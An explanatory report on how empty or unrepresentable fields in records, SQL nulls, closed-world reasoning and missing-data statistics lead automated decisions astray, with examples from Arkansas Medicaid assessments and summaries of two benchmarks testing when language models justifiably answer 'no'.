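# Absent Information in Data Schemas and Specification Failures in Automated Decisions

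## What an empty field can mean

Hospitals, insurers and government offices make many decisions by applying a fixed rule to a record, which holds answers to questions that somebody chose in advance. A "no" or an empty field can mean that someone looked and found nothing, that nobody looked, or that the question did not apply to the case, and the rule often cannot distinguish between these. Database theorists have argued about this problem since the 1970s, and statisticians have their own account of missing data. AI researchers face a related problem when the objective they write for a learning system omits something they care about.

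In Arkansas, Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people at home. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas briefing for people on the programme, describes how the state set their hours of care. From 2013, nurses chose the hours themselves after an assessment of more than 280 questions. From 2016, they still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer who fought the resulting cuts in court, kept a list of what he regarded as the algorithm's absurdities. In one case, an assessor had recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee.

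A *field* is one slot in a record, here "foot problems". The *schema* is the fixed list of fields in a record and the values each may take. A *null* marks a field as holding no value, and a *default value* is what goes into a field when nobody supplies a value. The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns the values into an outcome, which in Arkansas was the sorting into 23 groups.

The assessment came from interRAI, a coalition of health researchers whose forms are used in many US states and several countries. CIHI's *interRAI LTCF* (2023), a guide to the nursing-home version from the Canadian Institute for Health Information, lists the values the foot field allows. Code 0 means no foot problems. Codes 1 to 3 mean problems that leave walking unaffected, limit it or prevent it, and code 4 means the person has foot problems but does not walk for other reasons. There is no code for a missing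 foot. An assessor who takes the question literally will enter 0, and the record then looks the same as that of a person with two healthy feet.

The same Canadian guide counts a complete or partial foot amputation as a structural foot problem, and so does the home-care guide from CIHI (2026). The Arkansas entry was wrong by that definition, though it was true by the plain words of the question. It is also unclear whether the entry harmed the client. The algorithm used only about 60 of the questions, and foot problems may not have been among them. CIHI's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017) summarises a grouping formula with the same 23 groups, and it lists skin conditions among the inputs but does not name foot problems.

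The same family of forms has a better example a few questions away. For a person who cannot walk, Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *InterRAI Coding* (2026) tells assessors to enter 4 for difficulty in standing up, meaning that the problem occurs daily, but 0, "not present", for unsteady gait. CIHI gives the same instruction for people who cannot bear weight. Assessors who follow these instructions correctly give a wheelchair user the same gait entry as someone who walks perfectly well. The designers could have avoided this, since a neighbouring field on walking has a separate code, 8, for people who only use a wheelchair. A rule can recover the difference by checking gait together with the standing and walking fields, but not by checking gait alone.

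### Five situations behind one mark

At least five different situations can leave the same 0, or the same blank, in the foot field. Health-data standards already have codes for most of them. HL7, which maintains FHIR, a common format for exchanging medical records, publishes *DataAbsentReason*, a list of 15 coded reasons for a missing value. The table lists the closest code for each situation.

| Situation | Example with the foot field | What a careful decision-maker would do | Closest code from HL7 |
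| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looked for and not found | The nurse examined both feet and found them healthy | Answer "no" | None, since "no" is a value |
| Never looked for | The client kept their shoes on and the nurse did not ask | Go and check | not-asked, not-performed |
| Does not apply | The client has no feet | Drop the question, and ask what its absence implies | not-applicable |
| Known but not entered | A letter in the file describes an ulcer that nobody copied into the field | Search the rest of the file | as-text |
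| No field exists | The form has no question about feet | Change the form, or ask outside it | unsupported |

The last row differs in kind from the others because the record has no field to leave blank. A reader of the record can notice a blank field, but nothing on the page shows that a field is missing. The code "unsupported" makes sense only when one system passes a record to another that does have the field, because comparing the two shows what is missing. Someone working inside a single system can't make that comparison.

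*Unrepresented absence* is this report's working term, not an established one, for an absence that the schema records in the same way as a different situation. The gait code is an example, since 0 means both "walks steadily" and "does not walk". A blank with a coded reason beside it is not an example, even if someone needs the missing value.

Designers often make the distinction in one field but not in another. CIHI's home-care guide has separate codes for sex at birth when the person declined to answer, when the person was unable to answer, and when the assessor could not find out. But for where the person has lived over the past five years, the guide instructs assessors to enter 0 ("no") in exceptional circumstances where no source is available. This default "no" looks the same in the field as a "no" that a relative confirmed.

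A code for missing information can affect later calculations, as it does with height and weight. If a person refuses to be weighed, CIHI has the assessor enter a weight of 0.1. The software calculates body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and raises a high-risk alert for undernutrition if the index is at least 5 and below 19, unless the person is in the last stage of a disease. Someone who is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms has an index of about 16.5, which triggers the alert. If they refuse to be weighed, the index comes out at about 0.04, which is too low to trigger it. The minimum of 5 is sensible, and presumably stops placeholder weights from setting off false alarms. But it also means that a dangerously thin person who refuses to be weighed gets the same result as a well-nourished one. Anyone who knows that 0.1 is a code can see the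 refusal in the record, but the alert does not use it.

The amputee's case belongs under "does not apply", at least as the assessor understood the question, so the obvious repair is to add a "not applicable" value. This helps only if somebody also decides how the rule should treat that value. Suppose a state added it, and its rule gave extra hours to anyone with a foot code of 2 or 3 and none to anyone else. The amputee's code would change from 0 to "not applicable", which would make the record more accurate but leave the decision the same. If the designers instead stored the new value as 8 and the rule gave extra hours for any code of 2 or more, the amputee would get them by accident, and so would everyone else to whom the question did not apply.

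A "not applicable" code helps only if assessors use it consistently, so it needs a clear definition. The American Health Care Association's *CARE Tool Training Manual* (2016), for a US assessment of patients in therapy, reserves "not applicable" for tasks that nobody expects the patient to perform now or in the future. Therapists use a different code if they skipped a task because it was unsafe and cannot infer the patient's ability from the rest of the evaluation. A patient who cannot do the task for medical reasons gets the score for full dependence. A form with a single box for "not done" would have merged these three cases.

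### What databases do with a blank

Most organisations keep such records in relational databases, which store data in tables, and query them in a language called SQL. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model, proposed the null for cells without a value. A null is different from zero and from an empty piece of text. Checking whether a missing rating is greater than 4 therefore gives *unknown*, which SQL has as a third truth value alongside true and false. This scheme is called *three-valued logic*. Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* explains that "unknown and false" is false, because "and" requires both parts to be true, while "unknown or true" is true, because "or" requires only one. When the known part does not determine the result, the result is unknown.

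So far this is a reasonable way to handle ignorance. The difficulty comes at the end, when the query must either return a row or leave it out. SQL's WHERE clause, which filters rows, keeps a row only if the condition is true, so unknown has the same effect as false; the documentation of one commercial database, Snowflake's *Ternary logic*, states this outright. Stanford University's *NULL Values*, a page of course notes, works through a table called Listens with nine rows, of which row 9 has no rating. Here is one of its filters, cut down to a single column:

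```sql
SELECT listen_id FROM Listens WHERE rating <= 4.0
```

This returns three rows. The same query with "greater than 4.0" returns five. Together they return only eight of the table's nine rows, even though every number is either above 4.0 or not. Row 9 is in neither result, and the database gives no warning. Only a query that explicitly tests for nulls will find it.

A blank can also stay in and pick up an answer. SQL has a construction that assigns labels, and it too requires a condition to be true:

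```sql
SELECT listen_id,
       CASE WHEN rating > 4.0 THEN 'high' ELSE 'low' END
FROM Listens
```

Now all nine rows come back, and row 9 is labelled "low". For decisions about people, this is the more worrying pattern. If the rating were a score for care needs and the labels were "approve" and "refuse", a person whom nobody had assessed would get a refusal that looked like every other refusal. This can happen even if the programmer never thought about blanks, because the ELSE branch covers them.

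Libkin and Peterfreund (2023), in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic*, call three-valued logic one of the most often criticised aspects of SQL. When they showed users queries on which ordinary true-or-false logic would give a different result, the users consistently preferred the ordinary logic. That may be a good reason to change the language, but the change wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the rating in row 9 would still be unknown. With only two truth values, the comparison "rating > 4.0" must be either true or false for that row. If it is false, then "NOT (rating > 4.0)" is true, and a query with that condition keeps the row that SQL now drops.

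Codd came to think that one marker was too few. He proposed A-marks for values that apply but are missing and I-marks for values that do not apply, along with a four-valued logic. Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, mentions this proposal as a sign of the split among relational theorists, and he considers SQL's null a disaster. A designer who agrees with him can avoid nulls by keeping, for example, one table of people with a known salary and another of people known to have none. SQL kept a single null, so a database that stores a null for both the amputee's feet and the client who kept their shoes on merges the two cases again, as a blank instead of a 0.

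### Following the rule to the wrong result

A *specification failure* occurs when a system correctly follows a rule or objective that is not what its authors wanted. Two more familiar faults, software bugs and wrong data entries, can do the same harm to the person affected. With a software bug, the program departs from the rule. The Arkansas vendor's software, for example, mishandled cerebral palsy, and the remedy was to correct the code. With a wrong data entry, the recorded value departs from the schema's definitions, as when a nurse types 2 for a client whose condition calls for 3.

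An audit can find a bug by comparing the program with the written rule, and a wrong entry by comparing the entries with the manual. Neither comparison finds a fault with the gait field, because the Missouri assessor enters 0 as instructed and the program handles the 0 as designed. If a state then used that field alone to decide who needs help to prevent falls, and wheelchair users lost help that the state meant them to have, an auditor could find the fault only by comparing the outcome with what the state was trying to do.

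The amputee's case is harder to classify. Under the Canadian definition, the foot entry is a data error that better training would fix. But the form is partly at fault if a careful assessor can answer a question wrongly by reading it literally, and an agency that blames the nurse each time will keep getting the same entry. Not every unrepresented absence leads to a specification failure. The rule may ignore the field, or another field may record the missing distinction, as the standing and walking codes do for gait.

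Any system that turns records into decisions has to interpret a blank somehow, even if nobody chose the interpretation. In a rule-based system, either the programmer specifies it or the language's default applies, as with ELSE above. Some designers defer the decision. For example, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) published pseudocode for deciding which problems in a nursing-home resident, such as delirium, need a closer look. Each check can return triggered, not triggered or unknown. This is better than silently treating a blank as "no", but somebody must still write the part of the main program that handles the unknowns.

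In a learned system, one that fits its weights to past cases, whoever prepares the data usually decides what a blank means. CMS's *Risk Adjustment Technical Specifications* (2018) describes a statistical model that predicts outcomes for home-health patients, so that agencies with sicker patients do not look worse than they are. Each yes-or-no risk factor enters the model as 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is not. Neither value can record that nobody assessed the condition. An analyst who finds a blank can leave the patient out, add a column that marks the blank, or enter 0. If the analyst enters 0, the model multiplies its weight for the condition by zero, and the patient gets the same prediction as if a nurse had checked for the condition and found it absent. The model's estimate for patients coded 0 is then an average over both groups, weighted by their shares of the training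 data. Entering 0 applies the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever a record lacks is false, which is correct for some records.

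## When a missing record justifies the answer "no"

An airline's timetable is one such record. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the closed-world assumption and illustrated it with Air Canada flight 103. If an airline's database doesn't list that flight as connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader can safely conclude that it doesn't, because airlines enter every flight they run. Under the *open-world assumption*, whatever a record lacks is unknown, so the reader couldn't tell whether the flight connects the two cities.

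Reiter shows the difference with a small table of four teachers and three students, which has four entries for who teaches whom. A query asks which teachers do not teach student B. Two teachers have an entry for B, so under the closed-world assumption the answer is the other two. Under the open-world assumption the query returns nobody, because the table doesn't rule out that those two also teach B. A school could fix this by also recording the eight false pairs, but this is impractical in a larger database. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reports that Freebase, a large collaborative collection of facts, held more than 450,000 actors and 250,000 films. That makes over 112 billion possible pairings, almost all of them false. Storing only the true facts and treating the rest as false is a sensible way to save space, but as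 Reiter says, it presumes total knowledge of the domain. A school that didn't know whether a certain teacher taught a certain student could not use it.

Many programs also use rules to derive new facts from stored ones, and for them a missing fact is one that no rule can produce. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) described a method in which a program infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog treats "not" this way. Clark showed that the method yields only conclusions that follow from a "completed" database, in which a fact can hold only under the conditions written for it. Anyone who writes "not eligible for a waiver" in such a program therefore assumes that the program contains every ground for a waiver and every relevant fact about the applicant.

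The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction. If a doctor records only that a patient has type 1 or type 2 diabetes, neither type is provable by itself. The assumption therefore makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent *Horn* database, which contains no either-or statements of this kind. Ordinary tables of facts are Horn databases, so applying the assumption to them can produce a wrong answer but not a contradiction.

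A missing birthplace in Freebase does not justify the answer "no". Nickel and colleagues report that 71% of the people in Freebase had no place of birth listed, even though the schema made the field mandatory. Everyone was born somewhere, so each of these blanks must be a gap in the data. A program that treated a blank as "no" would still usually be right when asked "Was she born in Vienna?", because few people were born in any particular city. But if someone asked it about every possible birthplace for her, it would answer "no" each time, and one of those answers would be wrong.

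The open-world assumption avoids this mistake by treating every gap as unknown. But as Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a system that does this and holds only positive facts can never answer "no".

### Closing part of a record

The usual way out is the *local closed-world assumption*, which closes the parts of a record that someone knows to be complete and leaves the rest open. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planning program on this idea for Unix computers, where the command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory. After running it, the program can rule out any other file in that directory, though it still knows nothing about the directories it has not listed. The program keeps one store of facts and another of statements about where its facts are complete,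 and it answers a question in three steps:

1. If the fact is in the store, return its recorded value, true or false.
2. If it is not, check whether a completeness statement covers it, and if so return "false".
3. Otherwise return "unknown".

Without the second step, the program would waste a lot of effort. Golden and colleagues imagine it searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It contacts the airline and finds no such fare. Unless it has a statement that the airline's list is complete, it will then try every travel agent in several directories, some of them more than once.

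A complete record can also become incomplete. If the program has recorded the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer has that file's current length, so its record of lengths is no longer complete. The same happens if someone moves a new file into the directory. Golden and colleagues' program has to track these changes to determine whether its record is still complete.

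Machine-learning researchers use the name "local closed-world assumption" for a weaker assumption. Their models need to learn from both true and false facts, and knowledge bases rarely store false ones. Nickel and colleagues describe a common workaround. If the database has at least one value for a person and a relation, all other values are assumed false, and if it has none, nothing is assumed. This is sound for place of birth, because nobody has two, but it often fails for relations that can have several values. Razniewski and colleagues use an example database that lists Marie Curie as a Polish citizen and as a winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. It lacks her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the workaround would treat both as false. The workaround treats a list as complete because it has an entry, whereas Golden and colleagues' program closes a directory because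 a command has listed everything in it.

### The coverage condition

The *coverage* of a source is the range of cases for which it is complete. A missing entry justifies the answer "no" only if the source's coverage contains the scope of the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, write this as S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope that the evidence covers. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparison with an ideal database that holds every true fact about the domain. A real database is complete for a question if it returns the same answer as the ideal one.

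Both parts of the condition matter, as an example from Min and colleagues shows. Someone asks whether any paper at a fictional conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. In each of three cases the person has the same list of titles, and none of them contains the phrase:

- The list is the official index of the whole conference. The answer is "no".
- The list is the top 20 results of a keyword search. The answer is "unknown", because the search may have missed a paper.
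- The list is the official index of the main track. The answer is again "unknown", because the paper could be in another track.

The main-track index is official and has no gaps, but it covers only the main track, so it is easy to overestimate what it can show. If the phrase appears in none of its titles, the index justifies saying that no *main-track* paper has the phrase in its title. It doesn't justify saying the same of the whole conference, however carefully it is checked. A complete index of the whole conference can justify a "no" about the main track, because it includes every main-track paper.

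Reiter's timetable has the same limit. It can show that Air Canada has no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, but it cannot show that no airline has one. A source can also cover too short a period or leave out some people or events. For example, UK officials checked Child Benefit claims against travel data that lacked some return journeys.

Someone still has to establish that the source is complete. They may be able to do so because the body that creates the facts also keeps the list, as with an airline's flights or a university's enrolled students, or because the list matches an independent total. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a database with 218 winners of the physics Nobel. If 218 is the known number of winners, a physicist missing from the list did not win. For some questions, no complete list is possible even in principle. Einstein played the violin, but whether his hobbies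 also included walking or eating chocolate depends on what counts as a hobby. A missing entry in a "hobbies" field could not justify a firm "no" until someone had defined "hobby".

### When a record is only mostly complete

Few records about people meet the coverage condition exactly, but a missing entry in a fairly good record is still evidence for "no", and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. For example, doctors may enter a code for a medical condition. The *prevalence* p is the share of people who have the condition. The *sensitivity* s is the share of those people whose record carries the code. The *specificity* c is the share of people without the condition whose record does not carry the code.

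People with the condition but no code make up p(1 − s) of the population, and people with neither make up (1 − p)c. The chance that somebody without a code has the condition is therefore

$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)c}$$

Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 have the condition, that doctors code half of them, and that 1% of the other 900 are coded by mistake. Then 50 people have the condition without a code, and 891 have neither. Anyone who treats a missing code as a "no" will be wrong about 50 of these 941 people, or 5.3%. The table gives the result for other values of p and s, with the specificity fixed at 99%.

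| Sensitivity | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 25.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |

The top row is the limit s = 1, where the term p(1 − s) is zero, so a missing code means the person does not have the condition, however common it is. This is the coverage condition again. Razniewski and colleagues call the share of true facts that a database holds its *recall*, which corresponds to s here, and they define completeness as a recall of 1.

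The bottom row is the limiting case s = 1 − c, where people with the condition are no more likely to carry the code than people without it. The formula then reduces to p, so a missing code carries no information. This happens when a form has no field for the condition. Nobody has a record of the condition, whether or not they have it, so s = 0 and c = 1. The same holds if software fills a field with 0 for everyone.

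The table also shows that a high rate of correct "no" answers is poor evidence that a record is good, because the rate mostly reflects how rare the condition is. With a prevalence of 1%, a "no" from a worthless record is right 99% of the time. When prevalence is 40%, a "no" is wrong for one person in sixteen even if the record captures nine cases in ten. An agency that wants to know whether its missing entries mean anything has to measure the record's sensitivity, as researchers have done for many diagnosis codes.

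A single sensitivity figure can also mislead by hiding differences between groups. Even if doctors code 90% of cases among people who visit them, the sensitivity for people who never see a doctor is zero, so a missing code leaves their chance of having the condition at the prevalence for that group. The formula also doesn't determine how small the chance must be to justify answering "no". A 5% risk of error may be acceptable when deciding who gets a leaflet but not when deciding who loses home care.

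### Whether language models apply the condition

Language models now answer many questions from lists and records they are given, so they face the same choice between "no" and "unknown". Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well they choose. In CROWN-QA, by Min and colleagues, the evidence for every item omits the fact in question, and the model must decide whether that justifies a "no". *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the source does not cover the question, and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the source does cover it.

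The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of items about invented student records, grant rules, drug warnings, policies and conference proceedings. The two items in a pair share the question and the listed facts and differ only in coverage. In one pair, the first item lists three titles from a conference's "master index", and the second lists the same three from its "highlights digest". Half of the pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one, and the other half contrast a complete source with one that is complete for the wrong scope. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets half of the items right.

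Min and colleagues tested the small models Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often each model over-closed and under-closed, in that order, under five kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule given | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Coverage rule stated | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
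| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

Without the rule, all three models over-closed more than they under-closed, and Gemma answered "no" to about three quarters of the questions it should have left open. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raised overall accuracy for every model. Several other changes reduced one error but increased the other. For example, when Qwen reviewed its answers, its over-closure fell to 8.8%, but it failed to answer "no" in 42.3% of the cases where "no" was right.

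A complete index of the wrong collection misled the models less often than a partial source did. With no rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku answered "no" to both items in 13.3% of the pairs with a wrong-scope source, compared with 67.9% of the pairs with a partial source. Partial sources were hardest to recognise when only their names showed that they were partial, as with "highlights digest" or "activity feed". Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both items right in only 6.4% to 15.1% of these pairs. With the same prompt, they got both right in 94.9% to 100% of pairs when the text stated the coverage outright or in a close paraphrase.

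The lowest-scoring items are open to some dispute. The statement that a master index "lists these paper titles" does not strictly rule out other titles, and Min and colleagues set the correct labels when they generated the items rather than asking a panel of readers. Still, a careful reader would be unlikely to treat a highlights digest as exhaustive, and most of the models' errors came from doing so.

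A second part of CROWN-QA uses real conference proceedings and drug labels, where the direction of error depends much more on the model. With no rule in the prompt, Qwen gave the justified "no" for only 35.0% of the complete proceedings, and when the prompt stated the rule, it never did. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure to 88.7%. Claude Haiku, with the rule but no reasoning, was right on 99.2% of the complete proceedings but recognised a partial selection of titles as inconclusive only 3.0% of the time.

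Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, removed the need to judge coverage by stating in the prompt how the model should treat missing facts. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. The record says that it passed the tests and does not mention approval. The model sees three versions of the scenario:

- Under the open-world version, whether the service may go live is "unknown".
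- Under the closed-world version, the answer is "false".
- Under the local version, the prompt lists the kinds of fact that are complete. The answer is "false" if permission to go live is on the list and "unknown" if it is not.

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in three versions, for a total of 960 questions. In 192 of the scenarios, the answer depends on the version. The other 128 are controls, in which the record settles the answer regardless of the rule. Belardinelli and colleagues also report *core switch accuracy*, the share of the 192 scenarios in which a model gets all three versions right. The last two columns of the table cover only the local version of these 192 scenarios.

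| Model | All questions | Core switch accuracy | Fact declared complete: "false" is right | Fact left open: "unknown" is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
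| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |

Overall accuracy overstates how well most of these models perform. A program that ignores the stated rule and always treats missing facts as unknown would get 70% of the questions right, but it would make at least one error in each of the 192 scenarios. (Belardinelli and colleagues also report a simple baseline with 90% overall accuracy and no scenario fully correct. Those figures cannot both be right, because one error in each scenario limits overall accuracy to 80%.) Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear.

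The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium often answered "unknown" about a kind of fact that the prompt had declared complete, and this error accounts for almost all of their failures. Judging by the counts, it accounts for all of Mistral Medium's failures on the 192 scenarios. None of the three models ever treated a kind of fact as complete when the local version left it open. When Belardinelli and colleagues asked for an action instead of a truth value, the same models requested more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where they should have denied the request. In a benefits office, that would mean asking people for documents when the file already shows that their request should be denied.

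The two sets of results probably differ because each benchmark leaves something different for the model to work out. In CROWN-QA, the model has to infer from a phrase such as "highlights digest" that a list is partial, and a model that misses the hint will say "no". Scores jump when the text states the coverage, which supports this explanation. ClosureBench always states the coverage, so a model can't easily overlook that a record is partial and wrongly answer "no". The model still has to act on that statement when the record feels incomplete. For example, nobody has said whether the service has approval, so "unknown" is a tempting answer. The balance of right answers does not explain the difference, since "no" and "unknown" are equally common in the main part of CROWN-QA and in the 192 ClosureBench scenarios.

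But the direction of error does not depend on the benchmark alone. Qwen gave needless "unknown" answers on real documents, and DeepSeek V4 Flash is another exception. In a version of ClosureBench with one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek wrongly treated the partial source as complete in 29.7% of the relevant cases and failed to treat the complete source as complete in 4.7%.

The choice of models further limits the comparison. CROWN-QA included no models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Meta, and none of the larger models from Anthropic and Google. ClosureBench included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No model took both tests, so some of the contrast between over-closure and needless "unknown" answers may come from differences between the models rather than from how the questions state coverage.

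## Rubin's classes of missing data and the case they do not cover

A record can be too incomplete to show whether a particular person has a condition and still help an agency estimate how many people have it. Suppose 1,000 people claim a disability benefit, and the form asks whether an impairment limits their daily life. Of these claimants, 200 have such an impairment. The agency has an answer for 120 of the 200 and for 640 of the other 800, and every answer is correct.

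| | Answer on file | Blank | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impaired | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not impaired | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The agency sees 120 "yes" answers, 640 "no" answers and 240 blanks, but it can't tell which blanks belong to impaired claimants. If it reads the blanks as "no", it will conclude that 12% of claimants are impaired. If it drops them, it will get 120 out of 760, or 15.8%. The true share is 20%, because 80 of the blanks belong to impaired claimants. Dropping the blanks gives too low a figure because the agency has answers for only 60% of impaired claimants but 80% of the others. A larger sample would not help, since with a million claimants and the same rates, the two methods would still give 12% and 15.8%.

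### Three classes of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes missing values. The theory uses a *missingness indicator*, written R, which is 1 if the agency observed a value and 0 if it did not. The analyst then asks what the probability of R depends on. Let Y_obs stand for the values the agency has and Y_mis for the values it lacks. Statisticians now distinguish three classes, which Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate with a school survey of age, gender and obesity:

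- *Missing completely at random* (MCAR): P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R). The chance of a blank does not depend on the data at all. For example, some students accidentally lose their questionnaires.
- *Missing at random* (MAR): P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs). The chance of a blank may depend on values the school has, but once those are fixed it does not depend on the missing ones. For example, older teenagers rebel and refuse to give their weight, and the school knows everyone's age.
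- *Missing not at random* (MNAR): the probability of R still depends on Y_mis after the analyst has accounted for Y_obs. For example, obese students are embarrassed and leave the question blank.

The name "missing at random" misleads many readers because the blanks in the MAR example follow a clear pattern by age. Statisticians have also used the terms inconsistently. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR and used a separate condition, "observed at random". Rubin's MAR condition concerns only the pattern of blanks that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

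If the agency has only the column of answers, its data are MNAR, because impaired claimants are less likely to have an answer on file. But the class also depends on what else the agency knows. Suppose 520 of the claimants applied online, where the form requires an answer. The other 480 applied on paper, and clerks lost half of the paper answers, regardless of their content.

| Route | "Yes" | "No" | Blank | Actually impaired |
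| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online | 40 | 480 | 0 | 40 |
| Paper | 80 | 160 | 240 | 160 |

The totals are the same as before. But among paper applicants, impaired people are now no more likely than others to have a blank, so the data are MAR for an agency that knows each person's route. A third of the remaining paper answers are "yes", so the agency can estimate that 160 of the 480 paper applicants are impaired. Adding the 40 from online applications gives 200, the true number.

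In this situation statisticians call the missingness *ignorable*, meaning that an analyst can reach the right conclusions from a model of Y alone, without a model of R. The reason is visible in the likelihood, the probability of everything the agency observed. If θ describes how common impairment is and ψ describes how answers go missing, the likelihood is

$$L(\theta,\psi)=\int f(Y_{obs},Y_{mis}\mid\theta)\;P(R\mid Y_{obs},Y_{mis},\psi)\;dY_{mis}$$

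The integral adds up all the values that the blanks could hide. Under MAR, the factor for R does not contain Y_mis, so it moves outside the integral:

$$L(\theta,\psi)=P(R\mid Y_{obs},\psi)\;f(Y_{obs}\mid\theta)$$

The same value of θ maximizes this whether or not the analyst includes the factor for R. Rubin's result also requires θ and ψ to be "distinct", so that the analyst could learn nothing about how common impairment is from knowing how clerks lose forms. For inferences that rest on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, Rubin added the condition that the observed data are observed at random.

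Missingness can be ignorable in Rubin's sense even when the agency cannot ignore the blanks. In the example with two routes, the missingness is ignorable, but an agency that drops every blank and leaves out the route gets 15.8%. It gets 20% only if it uses the route column, which explains why answers are missing.

### Why the data cannot settle the class

The agency could use that method because clerks lost the paper answers regardless of content. It can't confirm from its records that the losses were unrelated to content. The table below gives four explanations of the agency's totals, ignoring the route for simplicity.

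| Share of claimants impaired | Chance of an answer if impaired | Chance of an answer if not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 100% | 72.7% |
| 15.8% | 76% | 76% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 36% | 33.3% | 100% |

Every row predicts 120 "yes" answers, 640 "no" answers and 240 blanks. The row with 15.8% is MCAR, and the other three are MNAR. No test on these totals can distinguish between the rows, because they differ only in what they imply about the blanks. Adding the route shows that all the blanks belong to paper applicants, but anywhere from 0 to 240 of the blanks could still belong to impaired people.

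*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that this holds in general. Any fitted MNAR model has two parts. The first predicts the visible values and the pattern of blanks, and the second predicts the hidden values from the visible ones. Only the first part affects how well the model fits the data. An analyst can therefore keep it and replace the second with a MAR assumption, which in a simple case like this one means that people with blanks resemble comparable people who answered. The new model fits exactly as well but may predict very different hidden values.

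A survey in Slovenia shows how much can depend on the choice. In 1990, a month before a plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know" to at least one question. Not voting would count as a "no", so the aim was to estimate the share who would both vote and favour independence. Molenberghs and colleagues compare several estimates, some from earlier work by Rubin and others, with the result of the vote.

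| Treatment of "don't know" | Estimated "yes" share |
| --- | --- |
| Drop everyone with a missing answer | 92.8% |
| MAR, using the two main questions | 89.2% |
| MAR, adding a question on secession | 88.3% |
| One MNAR model | 78.2% |
| No assumption | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Result of the plebiscite | 88.5% |

Dropping incomplete answers gave a figure above the top of the no-assumption range. This is possible because the method also discarded people whose position was already clear. For example, someone who said they would stay at home counted as a "no" whatever they thought about independence.

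The MAR estimates came closest to the plebiscite result, and Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for making MAR the main analysis. But this is one favourable case, and the evidence for MAR came from the vote, not the survey. A benefits agency will rarely have a comparable outside result to check its estimates against.

### What a causal graph adds

An analyst may still know something about why people leave a question blank. Mohan and Pearl represent this knowledge with a *missingness graph*, which has a node for each variable, a node for each R, and arrows from causes to effects. In the school survey, the data are MAR if an arrow runs from age to R, because the school knows every student's age. They are MNAR if an arrow runs from obesity to its own R, and MCAR if no arrow points to R.

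The graph's main use is to determine whether a quantity is *recoverable*, meaning that some method would estimate it correctly given enough data. If obesity affects its own R, as in the school survey, no algorithm can recover the joint distribution of age, gender and obesity, however large the sample. But Mohan and Pearl show that some MNAR problems are solvable. In one example, people's willingness to report their income depends on the income itself, but the analyst knows everyone's work experience, which is related to income.

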